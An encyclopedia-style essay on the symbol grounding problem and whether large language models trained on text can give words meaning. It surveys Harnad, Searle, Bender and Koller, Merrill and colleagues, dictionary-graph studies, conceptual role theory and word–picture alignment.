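# The symbol grounding problem and large language models

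## What is the symbol grounding problem?

The symbol grounding problem, in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, is the problem of how a symbol, such as a word, can mean something to the system that uses it, and not only to the people who read its output. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem in the late 1980s and published its standard statement in 1990. He had in mind the artificial intelligence of that period, which ran on symbols and hand-written rules. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have revived the problem because they learn mostly from text yet write fluently about animals, weather and elections.

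An example from January 2023 shows why people ask. ChatGPT, released two months earlier, could describe a cat about as well as an encyclopedia does. It could not produce images directly, but it could write SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a text format that specifies shapes, coordinates and colours for a web browser to display as a picture. The blog post *Drawing pictures of animals with ChatGPT* (2023) records ChatGPT's attempts to draw a series of animals this way. The cat was "an extremely minimal interpretation of a cat". The dog, elephant and walrus were jumbles of hill shapes with a blank, floating eye, and the monkey was roughly the elephant with its parts squeezed together. ChatGPT still described its drawings in cheerful terms. *Chatbot, draw!*, a collection of such pictures on another blog, AI Weirdness, includes one that ChatGPT presented as a cute magical pony with a white mane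 and a golden horn, though the picture falls short of that description.

The word "cat" in that system's sentences may have been about cats, even though the system drew them badly. Or it may have been only a string that fits well next to "whiskers" and "purr", which readers took to mean the animal. Leading models in 2026 draw cats well, but this doesn't settle which account was right. The dispute is about grounding, the connection that makes a symbol or internal state about something in the world.

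### Harnad's argument

Around 1990, many cognitive scientists held that thinking is the manipulation of symbols, and that the mind is related to the brain roughly as a program is to the computer that runs it. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) took this theory literally and began by defining a symbol system.

In summary, his definition's eight conditions require a system of physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer. Explicit rules, which are themselves strings of tokens, determine how tokens are combined and recombined, based only on their shapes and never on their meaning. The system includes both simple tokens and compound strings. Someone can systematically assign meanings to the whole system, including the rules.

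Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (2003), an encyclopedia entry with the same title as the paper, uses arithmetic as an example. The numeral "2" looks nothing like a pair of things, and the rules for adding depend only on its shape, but people can interpret the whole system as making true statements about numbers. A thermostat does not meet the definition, because the rule it seems to follow, turning on the furnace below 70 degrees, is not written anywhere inside it. Harnad insisted on all eight conditions because a looser definition loses its connection to the theory of computation, though he noted a colleague's worry that the two conditions about explicit rules might exclude some Turing machines.

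The definition already contains the difficulty. Meaning enters only with the last condition, and there it enters as something that an interpreter assigns.

Harnad supported his argument with a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the philosophers' term for a mental state's being about something. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching one batch to another. In Harnad's retelling, a program can correspond in Chinese for a lifetime without anyone being able to tell it from a native speaker. The symbolic theory implies that any computer running this program understands Chinese. But Searle could run the program by hand, matching symbols by their shapes, and still understand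 no Chinese. Since the theory itself holds that only the program matters, not the hardware, if Searle doesn't understand Chinese by running the program, the computer doesn't either.

The best-known reply is that Searle might have Chinese meanings going on in him without being aware of them. In the 2003 entry, Harnad dismisses this as a restatement of the thesis in dispute. He acknowledges that his dismissal relies on consciousness: Searle knows that the characters mean nothing to him because he would notice if they did. Anyone who thinks that meaning can exist without awareness therefore has little reason to be persuaded by the Chinese room argument.

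Harnad's own example depends less on awareness. It has two versions. In one, you want to learn Chinese as a second language, and all you have is a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. You look up a string of characters, find other strings, and look those up in turn, without arriving at what any of them means. Harnad calls learning Chinese this way difficult but not impossible, because cryptologists do something similar with ancient scripts and secret codes. They draw on a first language, experience of the world, word counts, and guesses about what an ancient people or an enemy government was likely to write about.

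In the other version, you have to learn Chinese as your first language from the same dictionary, so you have no other language to decode it into. Harnad thinks that nobody could do this, and that any mind made purely of symbols would be in the same situation. He adds in a footnote that the dictionary isn't essential, because the task would be just as hopeless with all of Chinese literature, including computer programs. Some thirty years later, language models were trained on something close to this.

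Harnad does not prove that this is impossible. He relies on an intuition about a person turning pages and comparing one dictionary entry with the next. That intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could do if it took in the statistics of an entire library at once, and much of the later dispute is about whether those statistics carry information about anything outside the text.

Both thought experiments depend on the difference between meaning that is intrinsic to a system and meaning that its readers give it. The word "cat" in a closed book refers to cats only because people who know English connect it with them, and without those people it would be just ink. The same word in the head of somebody thinking about a cat needs no reader. In the 2003 entry, Harnad says that a word inside a running computer is like the word in the book, because a calculator's digits mean no more to the calculator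 than pencilled sums mean to the paper. In 1990 he called meaning that depends on readers in this way "parasitic".

Harnad limited the problem to symbol systems offered as models of the human mind. An engineer who wants an automated dictionary doesn't need its symbols to have intrinsic meaning, so long as it works. But Harnad expected ungrounded systems to eventually make mistakes that reveal their lack of grounding. His example was a program that answers questions about a scene sensibly but turns out not to "know" that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. ChatGPT's walrus looks like a similar mistake, though a bad drawing can have more ordinary causes than missing meaning.

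### Harnad's proposed solution

A standard reply from defenders of the symbolic theory is to connect the symbol system to cameras and other sensors. Harnad thought this skipped the hard part, because most of what needs explaining is how the system works out which parts of the camera's input show horses. He proposed instead to build up from perception, using three kinds of representation.

An iconic representation is an internal copy of the pattern an object produces on the senses, such as the shape a horse projects onto the retina. A system can superimpose two copies to judge whether two sights are the same and how much they differ. It cannot identify what it sees from these copies alone, because horses project countless shapes, which blend gradually into those of mules and donkeys.

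A categorical representation is an icon filtered down to the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything one might confuse with them. Evolution could hardly have supplied a filter for every category people use, so people must learn most of them, and Harnad proposed that neural networks could do this learning. A network receives icons and feedback about their correct names, and adjusts its connections until it names them correctly. The system can then produce "horse" in the presence of horses, but Harnad does not count even this as meaning. A camera's image of a horse does not mean the horse, and a set of reliable labels is "just an inert taxonomy" until the labels can combine into statements.

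Symbolic representations are those combinations. Suppose that a system has learned "horse" from horses and "stripes" from striped things, and that someone then tells it

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes".

The system can recognise a zebra without having seen one before, by looking for something that passes both its test for horses and its test for stripes. The word "zebra" inherits its grounding from the two words that define it. Harnad held that the rest of a language can be built in the same way from a set of elementary names.

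His example from the Chinese dictionary is this same entry, which defines "zebra" with the characters for "horse" and "stripes". The dictionary defines those characters with more characters, whereas the learner connects them to actual horses and stripes.

The zebra is an easy example because the animal and the two things used to define it are all visible. "Justice" or "nevertheless" would need a much longer chain. Harnad called his scheme a sketch. He required a system built on it to meet the eight conditions and to be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. If it did so on a human scale, its meanings would be its own, as far as anyone could check. He granted that this would not guarantee subjective meaning.

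### How a language model works

A large language model is a neural network, a program containing a vast number of adjustable numbers, and nobody writes its rules about words by hand. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) outline how such a model processes text. The program first cuts text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. It replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a position in a space of very many dimensions. Layers of arithmetic then adjust each vector based on the tokens around it, so that "bat" ends up in a different position after "cricket" than after "cave". The network uses the result to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

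Training improves those probabilities. Say the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the network gives "mat" a probability of 0.1. If the text does go on with "mat", the training procedure nudges the adjustable numbers in whatever direction would have made "mat" likelier and its rivals less likely. In mathematical terms, it tries to lower the sum, over all positions t in the training text, of

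−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that actually stands at position t and p is the probability that the network gave it on the basis of the tokens before. A probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3 on this measure and a probability of 0.5 about 0.7. Models of the GPT-3 generation had more than a hundred billion adjustable numbers and trained on hundreds of billions of words. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, so "cat" comes to lie near "kitten" and far from "uranium", although nobody has told the network anything about either.

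After this stage, a network can continue texts but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, or train it further, often on people's judgements of its answers, to make it more helpful, less harmful and more accurate. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière remark that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

A text-trained model is trained only on text and code, while a multimodal model also learns from images, sound or video. In one common method, a network converts pictures and their captions into vectors in the same space and learns which picture belongs with which caption, so that a photograph of a cat ends up near the words "a cat". ChatGPT ran on a text-trained model in January 2023, but most leading models since then have been multimodal. This complicates the evidence, because a good drawing of a cat by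 a model that has seen many photographs of cats doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

### Does the argument reach neural networks?

Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems. Following an argument by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, he held that networks fail two of the eight conditions because their patterns of connections cannot be broken into parts that a formal grammar can recombine and an interpreter can read systematically. He listed this as one of their advantages, since a network that is not meant to be a symbol system does not face the symbol grounding problem. Taken literally, his 1990 argument does not apply to language models, because they are neural networks.

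Other parts of the same paper count against that reading. The networks Harnad describes receive sensory patterns, which connect the name "horse" to horses. A text-trained network receives tokens, whose shapes are as arbitrary as those of any symbol. In a footnote, Harnad also allows that if a symbolic simulation of a network can do everything a real network can, then networks are just a special family of symbolic programs. Today's language models are simulations of this sort, running on digital chips. In the next footnote, however, he warns against confusing what a system does with what it runs on. I do not think the paper settles whether its argument applies to ChatGPT.

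Coelho Mollo and Millière restate the problem as the "vector grounding problem" of whether the vectors inside a model are about anything beyond patterns in text. Replacing symbols with numbers does not obviously ground them, because the numbers may still be defined only by one another. But a word's shape is arbitrary, while the position of its vector reflects how people use the word, and this difference may matter. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) starts from it and looks for reference in the traces that human talk about the world has left in language. Harnad later denied that ChatGPT's words have the direct connection to their referents that grounding requires.

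### Five senses of grounding

People in this debate often talk past one another because "grounding" has several established uses. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

- Referential grounding is the link between a representation and the thing in the world that it stands for, as between the word "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding is the link between a word or concept and perception or action, as between "football" and the movements of kicking.
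- Relational grounding is the link between a word and other words, as between "bachelor" and "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they understand each other, for instance by asking someone to rephrase.
- Epistemic grounding is the link between words and a store of information, such as the medical rules that the early expert system MYCIN searched when it suggested diagnoses.

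With his example of horses and stripes, Harnad proposes sensorimotor grounding. His dictionary example is effective because the learner has plenty of relational grounding and still doesn't understand the words. A software company that calls its chatbot "grounded" because it looks up answers in a database is using the word in the epistemic sense, and this kind of grounding doesn't address the original problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that referential grounding is the sense at issue for language models. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

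### SVG and cross-modal coreference

The W3C, which sets web standards, defines SVG as a language for two-dimensional graphics based on XML, which marks up text with tags. A cat's head might be `<circle cx="50" cy="55" r="30"/>`, a circle of radius 30 centred 50 units from the left edge and 55 from the top. The left ear might be `<polygon points="25,40 28,10 48,26"/>`, a triangle with corners at those three points. TikZ, which scientists use for diagrams, and Processing, a programming language popular with artists, also turn text into pictures, and "drawing code" here refers to all three.

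SVG is text, and a model writes it token by token as it would write a recipe. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Scalable Vector Graphics-Driven Image Understanding* (2023) works in the other direction, converting images into SVG so that an off-the-shelf language model can process them. A text-trained model that draws in code is therefore still working with symbols, and Harnad's footnote about Chinese literature already includes everything that symbols can encode. But drawing code requires more precision than ordinary description. One can write that a cat has two pointed ears on top of its head without deciding exactly where they go, but the code has to give each ear a definite position, and anyone looking at the drawing can see when that position is wrong.

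When the same model has written both the sentence and the drawing, a further question is how the two are related inside it. In the sense relevant to grounding, cross-modal coreference means that a word and a depiction in another format stand for the same thing within one system.

In language technology the phrase usually refers to something more practical. Coreference resolution is the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing, and the multimodal version also uses an image. *Who are you referring to?* (2022) links the mentions in a long description of an image to boxes around the matching regions. In an example from *Plug-and-Adapt* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a text introduces "a person" and "another person" and later mentions "the woman", who is wearing a watch. The image shows which of the two she is.

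*Cross-Modal Coreference Alignment* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) extends the task to sound and video. To answer one question, a model has to identify who spoke a certain line in a television clip, then find that person's occupation in a written biography. Thirteen multimodal models averaged about 56% on multiple-choice questions within one medium and about 42% on questions across media. Most of the models were small, but the gap shows that competence in each medium separately doesn't guarantee a reliable link between them.

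In all of these tasks, the model receives a picture or clip that includes a particular woman, and there is a correct answer about which region shows her. A text-trained model that writes "cat" and then writes code to draw a cat has no picture to refer to and no particular cat to identify. A person can't determine whether the word and the code stand for the same thing in the model just by comparing the sentence with the finished drawing, because that person already knows what cats look like and may be making the connection themselves.

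## Why do some hold that text alone cannot give a model meaning?

Harnad argued in 1990 that nobody could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) applied his argument to programs that had learned from a whole library of text, which none had done when Harnad wrote. They objected to colleagues who described models such as BERT and GPT-2 as "understanding" language, and argued that a system that learns only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

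"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. It defines meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. This relation is a set M ⊆ E × I of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. A further relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its standing meaning s, which stays constant across uses. Someone who hears "Open the window!" gets the standing meaning from knowing English, then works out from the situation which window the speaker has in mind.

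Their argument runs as follows:

1. A language model learns only from form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone carries too little information for a learner to work out that relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, so their premise that it learns only from form is true by definition. This definition excludes much of what people now call a language model. Bender and Koller grant that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from photographs, dialogues marked for success, or sentence pairs that people have labelled with a relation such as "entailed". ChatGPT's developers fine-tuned it on people's judgements of its answers, which are arguably a record of which uses of words succeeded. Strictly, then, the argument covers the network after it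 was trained on text and before this fine-tuning.

Bender and Koller offer their account of meaning as a working definition, and philosophers who think meaning consists of relations among concepts reject it. The account also combines linguistic meaning, which belongs to the expression, with speaker meaning, which is what somebody intends by it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) connects the dispute to this older distinction. A system could conceivably understand what "coconut" means in English without ever intending anything. Bender and Koller deny that a language model has either kind of meaning, but a lack of intentions would rule out only speaker meaning.

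Most of the weight therefore falls on the claim that form carries too little information, and they defend it mainly with thought experiments.

### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands. They find telegraphs joined by an undersea cable and use them to message each other. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and in time learns to predict how B will answer A. O then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

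O manages small talk, because the replies only have to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks how it went. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can at best copy what B used to say to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this reply, but only because A supplies its meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon. O cannot help. Bender and Koller say that O would fail the Turing test at this point, provided A survived to judge it.

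Bender and Koller (2020) asked GPT-2 what someone chased by a bear should do if they had only sticks. One completion advised punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. They also had the model complete "Three plus five equals" five times. Four completions gave wrong numbers (seven, six, ten and five), and the other gave no number. They argued that this arithmetic problem was beyond any language model trained only on text.

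That last prediction failed the same year, when OpenAI described GPT-3. Trained on text alone, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly when its prompt included a few examples. Today's chatbots explain how to build a catapult, find faults in someone else's design and give sensible advice about bears. But most of them have also learned from images and human ratings, so they are less direct evidence than GPT-3's sums of what a model can learn from form alone.

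The prediction seems to have failed because of two assumptions. Bender and Koller reasoned that people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a network can generalise to messages it has never seen. They also held that the amount of form makes no difference, since O can listen for as long as he likes. But the variety of the text matters as well as the quantity. More years of listening to two people chat about their evenings would mostly bring more chat, whereas the web includes survival manuals, engineering textbooks and accounts of bear attacks.

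Part of the argument holds however well O converses, even if its advice about the bear is excellent. O has never seen a coconut and could not pick one out of a row of objects. And the fact that A can make sense of a message doesn't show that the message meant anything to its sender.

Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test because it could not connect its words to the world. If a model passes such tests, anyone who still accepts their conclusion can no longer cite the bear example as evidence for it. Bender and Koller considered a similar problem with translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without translated examples. If these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding. It is consistent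 to reply that a task does not require understanding, but if someone says this about every task, no conversation with a model could count against the argument.

Bender and Koller also cite research on how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from a screen. Toddlers learn a word best when they and an adult are paying attention to the same thing. But children hear a tiny fraction of the words that a language model processes, so these findings are weak evidence about what a different learner could get from far more text. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, judged it far from obvious that such models could ever achieve understanding by themselves, but knew of no definitive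 reason why they could not.

### Java without its outputs

Programming languages make the question more precise because a program has a fairly clear meaning, which is how it turns inputs into outputs. Bender and Koller imagine a model that is trained on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, without a compiler or any sample outputs, and then asked to run a program. In a companion case, a model is trained on English text and unrelated photographs, with nothing connecting the two, and then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and use them to show that the training data lack what the tests require.

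Current models can often work out what a short program will print. This does not settle the Java case, because their training text includes tutorials and forum posts that show code next to its output.

A better reply is that code contains clues about its outputs. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code works. A line such as `x = 3; assert x == 3` states that two expressions have the same value, and programmers mostly write assertions they expect to pass. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could use unit tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, which they count as partial grounding.

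Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how far such clues could take an ideal learner. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ, the text on either side of it. The learner may ask an "oracle", a source of always-correct answers, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. After finitely many questions it must give each expression e a representation μ(e). A separate procedure δ, which cannot consult the oracle, then compares two representations. The learner succeeds, or "emulates" the language, if

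δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) is true exactly when ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧

for every context and every pair of expressions that can occur in it. The same learner has to manage this for every language in some class, without knowing in advance which one it faces.

Their positive result is that assertions are enough for languages in which an expression has the same value in every context where it can occur, a property they call strong transparency. Simple arithmetic has this property. To represent an expression e, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until the oracle reports one equal in value to e, then uses that string's position as the representation. "2+2" and "4" then get the same number, and "5" gets a different one.

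A learner may not be able to emulate languages that lack strong transparency. Python is one such language, since the value of `x + 6` depends on what `x` is. Merrill and colleagues built a family of languages from Python programs that check whether a number n is less than M. Each language has a fixed M, which the learner doesn't know and which may be infinite. If M is infinite, the check is always true. Suppose the learner tries various values of n, the largest being one million, and the check is true each time. These answers fit an infinite M, but they also fit M = 1,000,001, for which the check is false for every n above one million. Wherever the learner stops, more than one language will fit the answers it has seen, so no learner can emulate every language in the family.

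The proof counts a learner as failing if it makes any error, so one that was right about every number up to a trillion but wrong about a larger one would still fail. If n has an upper limit, a learner can find where the check changes with few questions by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their definition tolerates no errors and that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect similar limits to apply. In their model, an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, whereas what "that dog" refers to depends on which dog is there.

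The negative result also may not be specific to text. A person who watched these programs run and saw what each one printed would be no better off, even after a million runs, because they would still have only finite evidence about an infinite range of cases. People who can see and touch things face this problem too.

The positive result is also limited because a successful learner can identify which expressions share a value, but its label for "2+2" could be 17 or 40,000, and nothing in the procedure connects that label with the number four. Merrill and colleagues make the same distinction. They write that if meaning consists of picking out objects in the world, an ungrounded system lacks it in a direct sense. They tested the further claim that such a system cannot even emulate understanding.

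### Harnad on direct and indirect grounding

In *Language writ large* (2025), a long dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad calls what ChatGPT can do astounding but still denies that it understands anything. He distinguishes two ways a word can be grounded.

Direct sensorimotor grounding comes from learning a category by trial and error. Harnad imagines a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. By eating and getting sick, the castaway learns which features mark the safe ones, and attaching a name to them afterwards is easy. Indirect verbal grounding comes from being told. Somebody who already knows the mushrooms can describe the safe kind and spare the castaway the illness, provided that the castaway already knows what the words in the description refer to. Harnad's case against language models can then be put like this:

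1. A description can ground a new word for a learner only if the words in it already have grounding for that learner.
2. So a learner must ground some words directly before descriptions can ground any others.
3. A text-trained model cannot ground any word directly, because it cannot perceive things or act on them.
4. So it cannot ground any word indirectly either.

Harnad argues that language models have no grounding at all, because verbal grounding depends on direct grounding, which they lack. They can still provide verbal grounding to others, because only the learner needs to know what the words refer to. A textbook can teach someone which mushrooms to avoid without knowing anything about mushrooms, and so can ChatGPT.

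The conclusion follows if one accepts the first premise, but that premise restates the dictionary argument and is open to the same doubt. A language model does not learn from one definition at a time, and the dispute is about whether its way of learning could give a word meaning without other words that are already understood.

Harnad needs to explain why ungrounded systems do so well, and he offers "hunches" about what he calls benign biases. At the scale of a model's training data, the pattern of what people say and don't say may resemble what they are talking about, even though a single sentence such as "The cat is on the mat" doesn't resemble a cat on a mat. Neural networks that learn a difficult category also come to represent its members as more alike and nonmembers as more different, much as people do. And if the linguist Noam Chomsky is right that some rules of grammar are limits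 on what people can think, a model trained on human text will pick up those limits too.

The dialogue reports no experiments testing these ideas. Accepting the first also means accepting much of the opposing view, because if the pattern of sentences resembles the pattern of facts, the text contains information about the world that a model could use. Harnad thinks this only narrows down what a model is likely to write and does not connect its words to anything.

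### How many words need direct grounding?

In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues (2014) used graphs to study how many words a learner must get from experience if most can be learned from descriptions. For four English dictionaries, they drew an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define. They left out words such as "if" and "the", which have grammatical functions but no referents.

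Many words in a dictionary never appear in its definitions. The researchers removed these, then removed the words that no longer appeared in any remaining definition, and repeated this until they could remove no more. They call the remaining words the kernel. Someone who knew every kernel word could learn the rest of the dictionary by looking words up in the right order.

An even smaller set is enough, because kernel words also define one another. If a dictionary defined "large" as "big" and "big" as "large", a reader would have to know one of the words already to learn the other. A reader who knows at least one word from every such loop can learn the rest of the dictionary from its definitions. Finding the smallest set that covers every loop is a notoriously hard computing problem. The researchers found the smallest set for the two smaller dictionaries and came close to it for the two larger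 ones.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (9%) | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (8%) | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12%) | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (12%) | 1,094 |

In each dictionary, the smallest set contains about 1.5% of the words or slightly less, and there are a huge number of such sets. Kernel words tend to be common ones that people learn young.

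On this view, a learner with direct experience of about a thousand well-chosen categories could in principle learn the rest from words. Someone who already understands "glee", "another" and "misfortune" can learn what "schadenfreude" means without having experienced it.

However, the figures come from a simplified model of definition. The researchers used only the first meaning of each word and ignored word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would count as the same definition. Dictionary definitions are also approximate and written for adults who already know a great deal. In *Language writ large*, Harnad warns against concluding that a child needs to ground only a thousand words, and he expects people to ground far more than the minimum.

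The graph also doesn't show that anyone could learn these words by experience, only that they would be sufficient if a learner knew them. Nobody can point to what an abstract word stands for, as they can point to a horse. Yet at least half the words in each of the smallest sets that Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found came from the kernel's tightly interlinked core, and those words were less concrete than core words picked at random.

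Harnad holds that a language model trained only on text has grounded none of the thousand words needed to define the rest, so the other 99% have no meaning for it either. But if a thousand grounded words are enough, a system would not have to experience most of what it talks about, and a fairly modest connection with the world could give meaning to its whole vocabulary.

### Circumventing the problem

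In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by using text written by people who had already connected their words with the world. They make this argument using category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the mappings between them, though the central comparison needs only sets.

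Somebody has a question, in a situation h. On the human route, this person consults reliable texts and interprets them, which yields a set of propositions P_human(h). On the other route, the person prompts a model and interprets its output, which yields P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, when everything in it also belongs to the human set. Suppose that Alice asks for the main inputs of photosynthesis, and the human set is light, carbon dioxide and water. "Light and carbon dioxide" is sound, though incomplete. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" is not, and Floridi and colleagues call any such failure a hallucination. A refusal to answer gives the empty set, which every set contains, so refusals are always sound.

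Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that the standard here is what people could conclude from their texts, not what is true. If reliable texts share an error, a model that repeats it counts as sound. In one of their examples, the customer-service chatbot of the payments company Klarna correctly answers a question about Python, but this counts as a failure because the company's documents don't cover programming. A model that discovered a truth nobody had written down would also be hallucinating, unless one imagines a human reader clever enough to have derived it from the texts.

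This comparison cannot establish whether a model has grounding. It concerns propositions that a person reads into the output, so its result would be the same whether or not the words meant anything to the model. The conclusion about grounding depends on another part of the diagram, an arrow for experience that runs from people to the world. Floridi and colleagues give the model no such arrow, reasoning that it only processes what people have produced. Their argument assumes that the model lacks this arrow and does not prove it mathematically.

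To support the view that text alone cannot give a model meaning, Floridi and colleagues compare how a person and a model learn that Paris is the capital of France. The person may visit the city, look at a map or read what others have written, while the model adjusts its parameters to fit sentences in which "Paris", "capital" and "France" occur together. But many people know about Paris only from reading. If reading connects their word "Paris" with the city, then a connection through other people's texts can be enough. Floridi and colleagues could answer that these readers have experience of other cities, but their argument would then depend on Harnad's requirement that some words be grounded directly before others can be grounded through them.

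Harnad accepts most of their analysis but thinks "circumvent" is too kind a word. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, a reply to their paper, he calls what models do cheating, like taking an exam with a superhuman set of crib notes. The charge makes sense if the exam is the Turing test and its purpose is to find out how human minds work. It is weaker if the question is only whether the word "cat" in a model refers to cats, since people can use a word to refer to something without having grounded the word themselves.

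Floridi and colleagues also write that a model can "inherit" the structure that people have given to language, but add that "inheritance is not possession". In ordinary usage, however, someone who inherits a house owns it. A pupil who first hears of Aristotle from a teacher can then talk about Aristotle, and many philosophers would say that the pupil's word inherits its reference from the teacher's. Circumventing a problem, by contrast, means getting by without what a solution would have provided. Inheritance and circumvention can both describe the same history, in which people deal with the world and write about it, and a model learns from what they wrote. The difference is whether the model's words refer to anything. Floridi and colleagues seem to give both answers. They allow that any referential relations a model has would be derivative, but elsewhere conclude that it has "no grounding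 at all, only borrowed patterns". A derivative connection is still a connection, so Floridi and colleagues need to explain why it does not count as grounding.

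## Can the pattern of relations among words fix what they refer to?

Harnad's dictionary argument assumes that knowing how words relate to one another doesn't help a learner who understands none of them. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject this assumption because they think a concept's relations to other concepts make up most of its meaning. Others go further and argue that the relations among words are enough to work out what the words refer to. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some nontrivial sense.

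### Conceptual role

According to conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its pattern of relations and inferences with other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, applied this theory to language models in reply to Bender and Koller. One of their examples is the physics equation f = m · a, which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining them. Most people can say little about what force and mass ultimately are, but their thoughts about the equation are still meaningful.

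Another example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or make them too small to see, or track them entirely online. Nobody who knows the word "stamp" has considered all these cases. People can still recognise them as stamps because a stamp is, very roughly, something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards were introduced, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

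Piantadosi and Hill also point to words such as "justice", which have no obvious referent, and to "the morning star" and "the evening star", which people once took for different things although both are Venus. These examples show that meaning involves more than reference, but not that a word for an ordinary object could mean what it does without referring to anything. Piantadosi and Hill partly accept this, since they treat reference as an optional part of a word's role that matters for some concepts and not for others. On their view, Bender and Koller's octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", much as people who don't know that water is H₂O lack part of the role of "water". Meaning then comes in degrees, and a model trained on text has some of it.

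Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model can learn conceptual roles from text because people's conceptual roles produced the text, just as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements because gravity produced those movements. Whether a particular model has succeeded depends on how its internal states relate to one another, and they hold that nobody can determine this from its training data or architecture alone. Their evidence that models have partly succeeded is mostly that models do well at tasks such as extending stories and answering factual questions. This evidence won't persuade anyone who thinks these tasks don't require understanding.

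A more basic objection is that a set of concepts could have all the right relations to one another without connecting to anything else, like the entries in Harnad's dictionary. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that even inferentialism, the view that a word's meaning lies in the inferences it permits, requires some interaction with the world. Piantadosi and Hill write that the right relationships allow you to determine the reference. This is plausible for a person who has to identify an unfamiliar stamp and can already recognise letters and payments, but less obvious for a system that can't yet recognise anything.

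### Matching words with pictures

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard has argued that the pattern of relations among words can fix what they refer to. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) quote his explanation in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*: people tend to use words together when the things they refer to occur together. For example, someone describing a hike is likely to mention mountains, trails and camping. Those words end up close together in a language model's representation space, just as the things are close together in people's experience. If the two patterns are similar enough, it may be possible to align them and identify which word refers to which thing.

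A small example shows how this could work. Suppose that a network trained only on text places "cat" and "dog" at a distance of 1, "cat" and "car" at 4, and "dog" and "car" at 3.5. Another network, trained only on pictures, has sorted its pictures into three unlabelled groups, A, B and C. The distances are 1 between A and B, 4 between A and C, and 3.5 between B and C. There are six ways to assign the three words to the three groups. For each one, take the difference between the picture distance and the word distance for every pair, square it, and add up the results:

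| A | B | C | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | car | 0 |
| dog | cat | car | 0.5 |
| car | dog | cat | 12.5 |
| dog | car | cat | 15.5 |
| car | cat | dog | 15.5 |
| cat | car | dog | 18 |

Only the correct assignment fits perfectly, and finding it requires no labelled pictures. But the assignment that swaps cats and dogs fits almost as well. If the picture network had placed A 3.7 from C and B 3.8 from C, the swapped assignment would have fitted better, with a misfit of 0.08 compared with 0.18 for the correct one.

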